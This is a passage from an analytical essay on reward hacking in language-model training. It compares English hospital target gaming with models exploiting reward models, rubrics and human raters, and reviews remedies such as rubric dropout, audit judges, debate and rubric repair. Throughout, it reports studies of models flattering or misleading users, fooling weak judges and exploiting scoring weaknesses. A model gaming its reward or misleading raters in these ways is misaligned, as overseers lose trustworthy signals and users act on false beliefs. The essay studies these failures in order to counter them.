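This doesn't prove that users reward being misled, because people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and people discussing their relationships may give a thumbs-up more readily than people fixing a spreadsheet. The tool also flagged conversations that could have caused harm, whether or not they did. In a small number of cases, users acted on a false belief that the chatbot had supported, and most of them went on believing it. Users who still hold the belief can't correct the chatbot with a thumbs-down, because they don't know that anything went wrong. Others sent messages that the chatbot had drafted and immediately regretted it. The researchers found no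 confirmed cases of harm from the chatbot's moral judgments, but they could detect harm only if a user mentioned it in the same conversation.

This finding matters for current training because, as Sharma and colleagues note, human feedback is still central, even though developers now also train on data that models write from a set of principles. They also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On invented prompts, it sometimes preferred the riskier answer, so developers could not rely on it to counteract users' preferences.

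### Errors that raters share and errors that cancel out

Some studies of human feedback show only that ratings are unreliable, which is a different problem from misleading outputs. Suppose nine raters each have a 70% chance of picking the better of two answers and make their mistakes independently. The majority will be right about 90% of the time. But if all nine pick whichever answer sounds more confident, the majority will be wrong whenever that answer is the worse one, and adding raters will not help.

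In 2023, Hosking and colleagues found several errors that crowdworkers shared. Crowdworkers gave little weight in their overall scores to factual errors or to misstatements of information from the request. More assertive answers also scored higher (correlation 0.68), though good answers may simply sound more assertive. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in answers that belonged to a different question, although they were told to judge facts regardless of the question. A poor first impression seems to have affected their other judgments.

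Of the models Hosking and colleagues compared, they describe only Llama 2 as trained on a large amount of human preference data. It sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality scores, which they call preliminary evidence that human feedback increases assertiveness. The models are now old, but the weaknesses were in the people judging the answers, who have presumably changed less.

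Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice if someone reversed their choices. Fifty people each compared pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices on a separate page. Four times per person, this page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant had picked an answer saying that Lucifer is called the morning star because of the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

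The experiment shows that people can readily justify a choice they never made, so their explanations are poor evidence that they chose carefully. It does not show that 91% of preference data are wrong, because nobody swaps raters' choices in ordinary training. The page also showed only one answer, so participants had to remember the text of the other to notice the swap. The experiment did not measure whether the answers were misleading.

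Ghafouri and colleagues accept that unstable choices can reflect a weak preference that may be worth learning, as when a rater picks answer A over B in three-quarters of contexts. But a rater who gives wildly different scores to a routine greeting probably has no preference at all. Developers can tell these cases apart only by asking the same rater the same question more than once.

Wu also tested how much wrong labels harm reward models by reversing a share of the choices in an older public dataset and training on the result. Reversing 10% of the choices lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which Wu takes as a warning that ordinary accuracy checks can miss bad data. The result is also partly reassuring, because a few random mistakes leave most of the ranking unchanged. But mistakes did more harm on the closest pairs, where real raters are also most likely to be unsure. Reversing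 the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed what the reward model had learned, while reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact.

With half the choices reversed at random, the labels carried no information. Picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers was no better than picking one at random, although the top score still rose with the number of answers, as the maximum of a growing set tends to. The scores also rose with the length of the answer (correlation 0.39, compared with 0.16 for a reward model trained on the original choices). A policy trained on these scores could therefore learn to write longer answers even though the labels contained no preference for length.

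## Where the comparison between hospitals and models holds and where it fails

English hospitals cut their waiting times, sometimes in ways that made other care worse. Similarly, training on human feedback raised language models' scores, sometimes while making their answers less accurate. A lesson from one case applies to the other only if the causes are also similar.

### Earlier comparisons

*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) uses the English health targets as a detailed example of gaming. It connects them to AI through Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the law in 1975. Central banks had tried to control inflation by targeting quantities that used to move with it, and in most cases the relationship had broken down. Training a neural network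 means adjusting its parameters to improve a number, so Thomas and Uminsky conclude that in deep learning the measure is the target by definition. A government has more choice, because it can publish waiting times without rewarding anyone for them.

Thomas and Uminsky's examples from AI nearly all involve people as well as software. Programs that mark essays in at least 22 American states rely mainly on features such as sentence length and vocabulary, and give good marks to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words. People also use fake clicks and fake followers to get websites to recommend their content. Thomas and Uminsky mention reward hacking, but say that the term usually refers to an algorithm's internal behaviour, whereas they are mainly interested in people and algorithms together. Their paper is therefore good evidence that people game software much as they game ministers'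 targets, but weaker evidence that a model in training resembles a hospital manager.

Thomas and Uminsky propose, among other remedies, using several measures together. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) objects that even one suitable measure of a risk is hard to choose, and that several may give conflicting results. The star ratings already drew on about 50 kinds of targets and combined them into one score. Thomas and Uminsky advise against combining measures this way, but the usual training methods need a single number for each answer.

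*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) proposes a general theory that covers governments, companies, animals, brains and AI. In this theory, a "regulator" with a goal rewards or selects "agents" according to a proxy for that goal. In Hanoi in 1902, for example, French officials who wanted fewer rats paid one cent for each rat's tail. Soon people noticed live rats without tails, and some residents were breeding rats for the bounty. According to John and colleagues, there is pressure to raise the proxy without serving the goal whenever rewards or selection depend on the proxy and the system is complex enough to offer ways of doing so. They add that other forces can hold this pressure back, so failure is not certain.

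A measure can stop tracking what it stands for without anyone intending it. In some species of fish, females prefer redder males, apparently because the usual red pigments are a sign of good health. Some males have evolved to make other red pigments, which may be easier to produce. This happened without planning, because redder males left more offspring whichever pigments they used. AI training resembles this process more than it resembles a hospital, although John and colleagues leave a full analysis of AI to others.

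In one of the 20 commentaries published with the article, Tuomas Pernu asks who decides what counts as failure, since an addictive drug harms the person while the brain's reward system works as it should. John and colleagues accept that the answer depends on whose goal is considered. For example, Meta's extra "Love" reactions were a success if the goal was to please users, but a failure if it was to give more helpful answers.

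In their response to the commentaries, they also distinguish "open" failure, where the proxy was poor to begin with, from "closed" failure, where optimising the proxy makes it worse. The star ratings were an open failure in critical care, where they had no clear relation to death rates and nobody showed that chasing stars was the reason. The eye clinic was a closed failure, because the target led to the delayed follow-up visits. Both kinds occur in AI too. The weak judge used by Mahmoud and colleagues was sometimes too generous even before training, and its mistakes made up a growing share of new credit as training went on. Relying more on a proxy may still help if the failure is open but tends to do more harm if it is closed.

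A theory this general cannot predict how much harm to expect. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which John and colleagues cite, about attributes that a proxy omits. The theorem's compactness condition can never hold if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Yet Neth gives an example with such a limit in which maximising happiness alone still sacrifices beauty and ends far from the best balance of the two. In another example the condition holds, but maximising the proxy leaves people slightly better off than before, because beauty cannot fall below zero. The condition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for harm.

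### Motive

Bevan and Hood expect the amount of gaming to depend on motive and opportunity, and divide public service providers into four types by motive.

"Saints" report their own failings. In 2000 St George's, a London trust, twice drew attention to poor results in its heart and lung transplant programme, and it stopped doing transplants before the government withdrew its status as a transplant centre. "Honest triers" neither volunteer nor hide their failures. The Bristol hospital where so many children died after heart surgery is an example, since it did not try to conceal its death rates. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the government's aims but game the targets when they have a reason and an opportunity. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Tony Blair that many patients could not book an appointment with their family doctor more than 48 hours ahead, because of a target to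 see patients within that time. "Rational maniacs" reject the government's aims and manipulate data to conceal what they are doing. An example is Harold Shipman, who seems to have been able to stop killing patients when he had good reason to think he was under suspicion.

Government by targets can work despite some gamers. It assumes that saints and honest triers outnumber them, and that the targets do not turn many honest people into gamers. If either assumption is false, the good measures have to cover so much of what matters that gaming can do little damage. Bevan and Hood judge the first assumption "not proven" for the health service, because nobody had audited gaming systematically. They consider the second unsafe and find too much gaming to rely on the good measures alone.

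The second assumption can fail through what Bevan and Hood call a "Gresham's law" of gaming, after the old principle that bad money drives out good. A manager who reports honestly may get no stars while a neighbour who alters the records gets three. After a few years, honest managers learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. Thomas and Uminsky describe something similar in American schools, where some teachers raised their pupils' test scores by cheating. A teacher who did not cheat could then lose their job because their pupils' scores appeared to fall back to average. Bevan and Hood believe the star ratings increased the share of gamers, but they had no figures over time to show it.

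None of the four types describes a policy, because training can produce gaming without any motive. Wang and Huang suggest testing whether a system at least behaves as if it had an objective by varying its budget and how much of that budget each quality uses, then checking whether its choices are consistent with one another.

Gaming can become common even if it is rare at the start. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers use a trick that the reward model scores 0.2 higher than an honest answer. Under the usual drift penalty, weighted by β, the optimal policy multiplies the original frequency of each answer by e^(score/β), then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

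| β (strength of the drift penalty) | Advantage multiplies the trick's odds by | Share of answers that use the trick |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 36% |
| 0.02 | 22,000 | 99.6% |

Real training usually stops short of this optimum, and it cannot reinforce a trick that never appears among the answers it samples. But whether gaming stays rare depends on how much the trick increases the reward and how hard developers optimise. In the health service it depended partly on people's consciences, which could stop them from gaming even when the reward was large. The four types are therefore a misleading guide to models. The Gresham effect is a better analogy, since in both cases gaming displaces honest work because it is rewarded, although managers have to learn that it is, while training makes the shift automatically.

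A commentary on John and colleagues by Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers adds another difference. A child who hears "time to put the tablet down" may place it on the table and go on watching, despite knowing what the parent meant. The hospital managers who put trolleys in hallways and called them beds presumably also knew what was meant. Ullman and Bridgers argue that failures with machines are usually different, because an engineer who looks at a reward formula sees the goal behind it, while the machine has only the formula. Today's chatbots are good at working out what a user means, but the training algorithm still adjusts them according to the score, whether or not the score reflects the goal behind it.

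### Knowledge of the measure

Managers could read the targets, so an ambulance service that wanted to alter its records knew which response times to change. Mihnea Moldoveanu, another commentator, gives the example of a salesperson with $4 million of sales to close in a year. Each quarter, the commission is 10% on the first million dollars, 15% on the second and 20% on anything more. Spreading the sales evenly over the year earns $400,000, while closing them all in one quarter earns $650,000. Moldoveanu argues that agents can usually outwit their regulators like this because employers hire them for knowing more about the job. John and colleagues reply that agents need not be sophisticated, and cite the fish as an example.

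A measure usually affects a policy only through rewards, so training can make a trick more common only after the policy has produced it, either by chance or because it already tended to. The ratchet effect, in which managers hold back to avoid a harder target, is therefore a poor prediction for models. A policy that held back in ordinary training would get a lower score, and training would make that behaviour less common. It could hold back successfully only by using information about the training to plan around it.

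Threshold effects may also differ. English ambulance services tried only to meet their 75% target. Li and colleagues rewarded a model for answers under 200 tokens, and it used eight tokens to answer one problem, although 199 would have earned the same point for length. This is only one example, but a policy has no obvious reason to stop at a threshold it has no access to.

Secrecy also protects a hospital target more than it protects a reward formula. Bevan and Hood think that publishing the targets in full while they were in force made gaming worse. The inquiry into Shipman's murders recommended monitoring deaths at family doctors' practices with a method that, judging by historical records, would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood doubt that it would have caught him if he had known the threshold, because he could have kept the number of deaths below it. A policy, however, can find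 a weakness in a hidden reward formula by trial and error. Keeping a measure out of the rewards altogether does protect it. The panel of judges used by Mahmoud and colleagues remained useful partly because the policy never trained on its verdicts.

On this point, the hospitals' record is a weak analogy for most training. The analogy is closer if the model can see how it will be marked, as when a programming agent has access to the tests for its own code.

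### Layers between the measure and the people it serves

The health service had several layers of targets. The Treasury attached about ten health targets to the department's budget, the department rated the trusts, and managers in the trusts put pressure on their staff. John and colleagues point out that a body can be a regulator at one level and an agent at the next, and that each level adds another proxy that can fail. They mention a large bank that rewarded branch managers for customer satisfaction and soon found that it was rewarding some of its least profitable branches.

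In human-feedback training, the extra layer is the reward model, which only approximates the raters' judgments. A trick that raises its score may not fool any person, as with the Meta chatbot's repeated goodbyes.

Some tricks that earn reward in training also fool people, as in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues and in the simulated shop. In both cases, however, the researchers designed the training signal to resemble the judgment of people who lack some of the facts, so the results don't show what share of a typical reward model's errors would mislead a person.

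A false hospital figure went directly into the results that ministers used. The extra layer in AI training gives some protection, but only if somebody reads the model's answers. A developer who watches only the training score is in much the same position as those ministers.

So the hospital record is a weak analogy for training with a learned reward model, and it probably makes people look easier to fool than they are. It is a better guide to training in which a program checks the work directly. Software tests, like the A&E clock, measure the work itself rather than imitating someone's opinion of it.

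### The evaluator's incentives

The people who ran the target system also wanted good results. Bevan and Hood call the lack of systematic checks on hospitals' data an "audit hole", and say that a suspicious reader could see it as a game of "Nelson's eye", after the admiral who is said to have put a telescope to his blind eye so that he would not see an order to withdraw. A minister who had promised shorter waits had little to gain from learning that some of the improvement was false. In the Soviet Union, the officials who supervised factories depended on the same indicators as the factories, and tolerated or even encouraged gaming. When Bevan and Hood were writing, the English audit hole was getting wider, as responsibility for checking data quality was moving to a regulator with no staff based in hospitals.

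Milind Watve, in a commentary on John and colleagues, describes how this can happen without any central authority. Journals want citations, and researchers want to publish in highly cited journals, so both benefit when citation counts rise. Universities and funders benefit too, because counting citations takes less work than reading a candidate's papers. A measure can deteriorate quickly when everyone who could challenge it benefits from its rise.

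AI developers are in a similar position. The same company often builds the reward model, trains the policy, chooses the evaluations and decides whether to release the result. Better scores also help it sell the product. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' unease, but this does not show that the company preferred not to know about the problem. It later published an account of its mistake, which few of the hospitals that gamed their targets did voluntarily.

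Developers also face financial pressure that ministers mostly escape. John and colleagues argue that proxies fail less badly when something selects among the regulators themselves. A company whose internal targets drift too far from what customers will pay for loses money and may go bankrupt. Developers therefore have a strong reason to fix a model that writes broken code, because programmers notice when code doesn't run, but less reason to fix one that is pleasant and wrong. Social media companies have had a similar problem. In another commentary, Claire Robertson and colleagues write that people say they want accurate and positive posts, while feeds that maximise attention promote hostile ones. They propose a prominent button for rejecting such posts, but John and colleagues reply that companies may not add one because it would not make them money.

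The hospital record is a more useful guide to the behavior of evaluators than to motive or knowledge, because the evaluators are people and institutions in both cases. It can help identify where problems may arise, particularly where the body that sets a measure also benefits from a good result. But it isn't evidence of how often AI developers ignore such problems, and most of the evidence about their decisions comes from the companies themselves.

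### Reversibility

Nobody can rerun the English health service without star ratings, so Bevan and Hood treat Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland as a natural experiment. This comparison helps, but the unexplained fall in heart attack deaths suggests that those countries also differed from England in other ways. Developers can compare versions of a model on the same prompts, or retrain it with a suspected fault removed, as Chandna and colleagues did. The effects of training therefore need not be as uncertain as those of hospital targets.

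Models are also easier to restore than hospitals, because a developer can reload an earlier copy and get back exactly the model it had. OpenAI began withdrawing its update within four days of releasing it. After a hospital target is abolished, managers still remember how they met it, and a trust that moved its ambulances into town has to move them back. Ending an incentive can even leave a problem worse than it was. When the Hanoi authorities stopped paying for rat tails, people released the rats they had bred, and the city ended up with more rats than before.

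Reloading the model does not help people who have already acted on its advice, just as ending the waiting-time target would not have restored the sight of the eye clinic's patients. Comparing two versions of a model still requires someone who can tell which answers are better. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared two versions on identical questions, but its two judge models disagreed so sharply about the scientific answers that the comparison was inconclusive.

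## Checks on what the measure leaves out

Bevan and Hood wanted to keep targets but make them harder to game, by leaving managers uncertain about what would count, auditing the data and sending inspectors. The alternatives to targets, such as grants for particular activities or direct orders from the centre, had a long history and serious problems of their own. AI developers have tried something similar to each of Bevan and Hood's three proposals. They have also tried to help raters, and to rewrite the score as models learn to exploit it.

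### Uncertainty about what will be scored

A manager who knows exactly how a target works also knows what is safe to neglect. Bevan and Hood therefore recommend that governments publish the procedure before an assessment but withhold the details until afterwards. They compare this to speed cameras. Drivers can look up where the cameras are, but they don't know which ones are working or what speed sets them off.

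Bevan and Hood use the example of Harold Shipman to show why secrecy matters, since he could have kept his murders below a known alarm threshold. They add that a published alarm would probably miss another murderer like him while putting many innocent doctors under suspicion.

In a hospital, uncertainty about what assessors will ask can address both omission and measurement error. A ward manager who thinks this year's assessors might ask about late medicines has a reason to give medicines on time, even if the assessors never ask.

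Secrecy alone does little against a policy, which can find a weakness by trial and error, but changing the score at every step makes each weakness pay less often. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove a random part of each rubric at every training step, usually about 30% or 50% of the criteria, and always keep at least three. The reward for an answer is

reward = Σ (m × w × s) / Σ (m × w)

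where w is a criterion's weight, s is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets it and 0 if not, and m is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if it doesn't. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one go, so the method needs no extra calls to the judge.

All answers to a prompt are scored on the same draw of criteria, because the training algorithm reinforces an answer according to how it scores against the others. Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria, of which answer A meets the first three and answer B the first five. With separate draws, A's reward might depend on the first three criteria and B's on the last three. A would score 3/3 and B 2/3, although B meets every criterion that A does and two more. B can never score below A if they share a draw.

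Over many steps, dropout favours the same answers as the full rubric, but less consistently when an answer's advantage comes from only a few criteria. Suppose one answer is 10 points ahead of its group because of a single heavy criterion, and another is 10 points ahead because it gains one point on each of ten criteria. If every criterion has a 50% chance of counting, both are 5 points ahead on average, but the first answer's lead is always either 10 or zero, while the second's is between 3 and 7 about nine times out of ten. Training should therefore learn a trick that satisfies one criterion more slowly than it learns a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have shown that it explains their results.

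Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters were trained on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models' answers to separate test questions. Without dropout, the largest medical model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge climbed to 72%. The decline was steeper in science.

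| Share of criteria removed (largest model, science) | Stronger judge's peak score | Average score late in training | Fall from the peak by step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 21.5 points |
| About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 18.0 points |
| About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 16.4 points |

Dropout raised the late average by up to 7 points but did not prevent the decline. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have worked better than continuing either dropout run to the end, though developers could have identified that peak only with the stronger judge.

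The largest gain on the medical benchmark was 3 points, for the model with 4 billion parameters, and it is doubtful. The model averaged 23.2% with no criteria removed and 26.2% with half removed, but a second run with half removed averaged only 23.1%. Yang and colleagues ran most of their other settings only once. For the largest medical model, removing 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than removing none, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good.

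Rubrics also contain overlapping criteria. If two criteria cover nearly the same thing and each independently has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried removing similar criteria together. They report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the largest was again for the medium-sized medical model, and an earlier pair of runs gave the opposite result.

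Randomly dropping criteria cannot make up for a criterion that nobody wrote. Unlike a hospital manager, who can worry about something that has never counted before, a model learns only from criteria that sometimes count. If no criterion penalises irrelevant advice, the model can add it at every step without losing any reward, whichever criteria are kept. Dropout might still help with omitted qualities indirectly, by discouraging stock phrases and layouts that crowd them out. But it mainly limits how much a model gains from the judge's mistakes, so it is a check on measurement error.

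### Independent audit

The NHS in England had a main regulator, two national audit bodies and, by a count Bevan and Hood cite, nearly 20 other organisations that oversaw or assessed health care. None of them systematically checked the data behind the star ratings. Occasional checks did find problems. Of the nine trusts that had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, four discovered it themselves, and the other five cases emerged only after pressure from outsiders. Three trusts had been doing it for about three years or more. Bevan and Hood recommend a body to supply and audit the figures, like the "Office of Performance Data" that Robert Behn proposed in 2001.

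Auditing the figures addresses measurement error. It would have exposed the ambulance services that altered their response times, but the eye clinic would have passed because its waiting times were accurate.

In training, the nearest equivalent is a judge whose verdicts never affect the reward, like the stronger judge in the dropout experiment. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one for models that answer questions about images. One of its measures directly tests whether the reward gives credit to bad answers. It takes only the answers that the training reward scored above the original model's, and counts how many of them the independent judge identifies as reward hacking.

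The main drawback of the stronger judge used by Yang and colleagues is its price, about 20 times that of the training judge per token, so they could afford it only for periodic tests. The stronger judge can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias would shift all its scores by the same amount, so it could not make them fall while the training judge's scores rose. But a judge's errors can change as the model changes. A judge biased against long answers, for example, will give lower scores as the answers get longer, whether or not they are getting worse.

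A stronger judge that uses the same rubric will also miss whatever the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues found the bloated medical answers by having judges compare answers without the rubric, so this kind of audit also checks for omissions. It still depends on what those judges notice and what they are instructed to value.

Developers can also make an audit less reliable by using it too often. If they train twenty versions of a model and release the one with the highest audit score, they have begun to optimise for that score. This is much weaker optimisation than thousands of training steps would be, but it still favours versions whose faults the auditor overlooks.

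### Inspections and expert review

An inspector who visits a hospital can discover a problem that nobody thought to measure. Bevan and Hood recommend combining random visits with face-to-face questioning, particularly for complicated organisations such as acute hospitals. They cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors received a useful tip-off from a member of staff on nearly every visit. Staff at the children's heart surgery unit in Bristol were distressed by what was happening, so a visit might have revealed the problem when statistics alone did not.

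Inspections can address both omission and measurement error, because an inspector can compare the records with what staff describe and follow up an unexpected complaint. But they are expensive, and England was moving away from them. The system due to replace the star ratings relied more on self-assessment and existing data. In the United States, the main hospital accreditation body had been trying since the 1990s to monitor hospitals continuously through indicators, but it still based accreditation on an inspection every three years.

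For a language model, the closest equivalent is an expert who has the source text and plenty of time to read a sample of answers. Such a reader could have found the evidence that a rater with three minutes missed, which showed that the Belphins in the science-fiction story were robots. But Wen and colleagues gave all the raters in each task the same time limit, so their experiment cannot show how many more of the trained model's mistakes raters would have caught with more time. The unaided specialists in the *DeepFact* study showed that expertise is not always enough.

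Random samples often miss rare faults. If 5% of answers have a fault, a random sample of 200 will almost certainly include some of them. If one answer in a thousand has it, the sample has an 82% chance of including none. In the experiment where a chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour only in the 2% of users who rewarded it, a sample of 200 conversations would include about four with such users, and a reviewer would have to notice what those four had in common.

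A model has no staff to tip off a reviewer. Examining its internal activations is perhaps the nearest substitute, but the probe Wen and colleagues tried did little better than guessing. Human reviewers also need the authority to act on what they find. OpenAI, for example, released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease.

### Help for raters

Experts are scarce, so researchers have looked for ways to help ordinary raters judge more accurately. This help mainly addresses measurement error, since raters answer the same question with better information. It can also reveal an omission if it draws attention to something the instructions didn't mention.

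*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes 2024 work in which raters who could read a model's critiques of computer code caught more bugs than raters without them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that CriticGPT, the model that wrote those critiques, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

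More recent results suggest that help can make people worse at the most important part of the job. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. The most common answer among three people working without help was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet model. But on 12.7% of all questions, the people were right and the model was wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78%.

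The researchers tested two kinds of help for raters. In the first, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a reason. In the second, Google's Gemini divided the question into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7% with the first and 64.5% with the second. But on questions Sonnet got wrong alone, raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the list of answers. On questions Gemini got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the divided task. Raters improved on questions the models already got right, where an overseer has no error to correct.

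Raters often seem to have followed the model. In one set of questions about deception, when the model's first choice was wrong but another answer on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time. That is worse than picking at random, even though they couldn't see which answer the model ranked first. With the second method, the model had filled in 96% of the parts in one set of questions, so raters had little to do except approve its work. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison between the groups does not prove that the help caused the difference. But the result fits the problem described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), that it is hard to help people who can already see an answer from an AI system they know is usually right.

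Debate is meant to avoid this by having two copies of a model defend opposite answers while the rater acts as judge and chooses between them. The hope is that a false claim will be harder to defend when an opponent can point out its flaws. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had people judge claims about ten scientific and technical subjects that most of them knew little about. Around half of the judges started with a false belief about the subject. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar experiment with claims about COVID-19. Both studies compared debate with a single AI adviser who argued for one answer, which could be right or wrong.

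| Study | Kind of help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The single adviser is closer to ordinary human-feedback training, where nobody argues against the answer, and it did not help in either study. Debate did help, but the judges in the study by Carro and colleagues chose between two statements, so 57.6% is not far above chance. Groups of judges with differently weighted votes did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions, but the evidence is very weak (50.6% to 58.4%, p = 1.0). When weaker models replaced the human judges, debate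 helped some and harmed others.

Debaters can also win by style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical style designed to exploit biases in human judgment. The style moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers had kept only debates in which the style swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect of such rhetoric may be smaller. But training would select arguments similarly, since it reinforces whatever sways the judge.

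*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate during training, with a weaker model as the judge. One policy solved mathematics problems and wrote critiques of the solutions. If the judge's votes gave a solution a reward of r, the critique received 1 − r. Without critiques, the policy learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers, and its accuracy fell after an early peak of 72.6%. With critiques, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up for much longer. Training on the correct answers themselves reached 77.3%.

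The critic also exploited the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left less room for careful explanation. Training with debate was also slower, partly because half of each batch went to the critic.

A full debate may not be worth running. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which again used models as judges, found that in code and logic tasks most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement and that rebuttals added nothing. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

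For programs, a model could also write harder tests for the rater to run. This would address the weakness in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where raters mostly tried simple inputs. But a test also needs the correct output, which the rater may not know for a hard problem. Even without it, a very large input can reveal a program that crashes or never finishes.

Wen and colleagues compared answers from before and after training, but none of these experiments with people did. Some mistakes survive training because raters tend to miss them, and help that reveals ordinary mistakes may work less well on these.

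### Rewriting the rubric

Developers can also revise the score when they see how a model is exploiting it, as *MetaRubric* does between stages of training. A language model reads the policy's recent answers and rewrites one unclear criterion at a time. For the stent patient, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location", so that an answer can no longer earn credit by remarking that guidelines differ between regions. The method accepts a revision only if it brings the judge into closer agreement with a reference panel on separate answers and a reviewing model confirms that the requirement is still the same. It also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often, within limits that stop a minor criterion from outweighing an essential one.

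By the end of training on medical conversations, the method had revised 45.2% of the criteria. The trained model scored 13.02% on the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard, compared with 10.56% after ordinary training with a fixed rubric. Using the original wording and weights with the rest of the method lowered the score by 3.17 points. But a new model trained from the start on the finished rubric scored only 9.04%, so the new wording does not seem to be better in general. The researchers suggest that it helps because it responds to the errors the model is making at the time. They trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

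A revision has to keep the original requirement, so this method addresses measurement error but not omissions. Without this restriction, revisions made in response to the policy's answers might shift the rubric towards whatever the policy already does.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also looks for missing criteria, but before training begins. One model tries to write a bad answer that satisfies the whole rubric. If a second model confirms that the answer has a serious fault, a third revises the rubric to catch it. For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might give full marks to an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia. The revision would add a check for that error. This method addresses omission as well as measurement error, because the new criterion can cover something the original rubric never mentioned.

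Across nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time on average, up from 70.1% for the originals. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the improvement seems to have come from better criteria rather than longer lists. When the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing bad answers, the average rose only to 71.7%, and the revised rubrics did worse than the originals on two of the nine sets.

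The process can take up to seven rounds for each rubric, with several model calls in each. It also cannot repair a fault that the attacking model doesn't find or the second model doesn't detect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's method of updating a proxy requires designers to know how much the omitted qualities are worth. Here the second model supplies this valuation, so any quality it overlooks can still be missing from the rubric after the last round.
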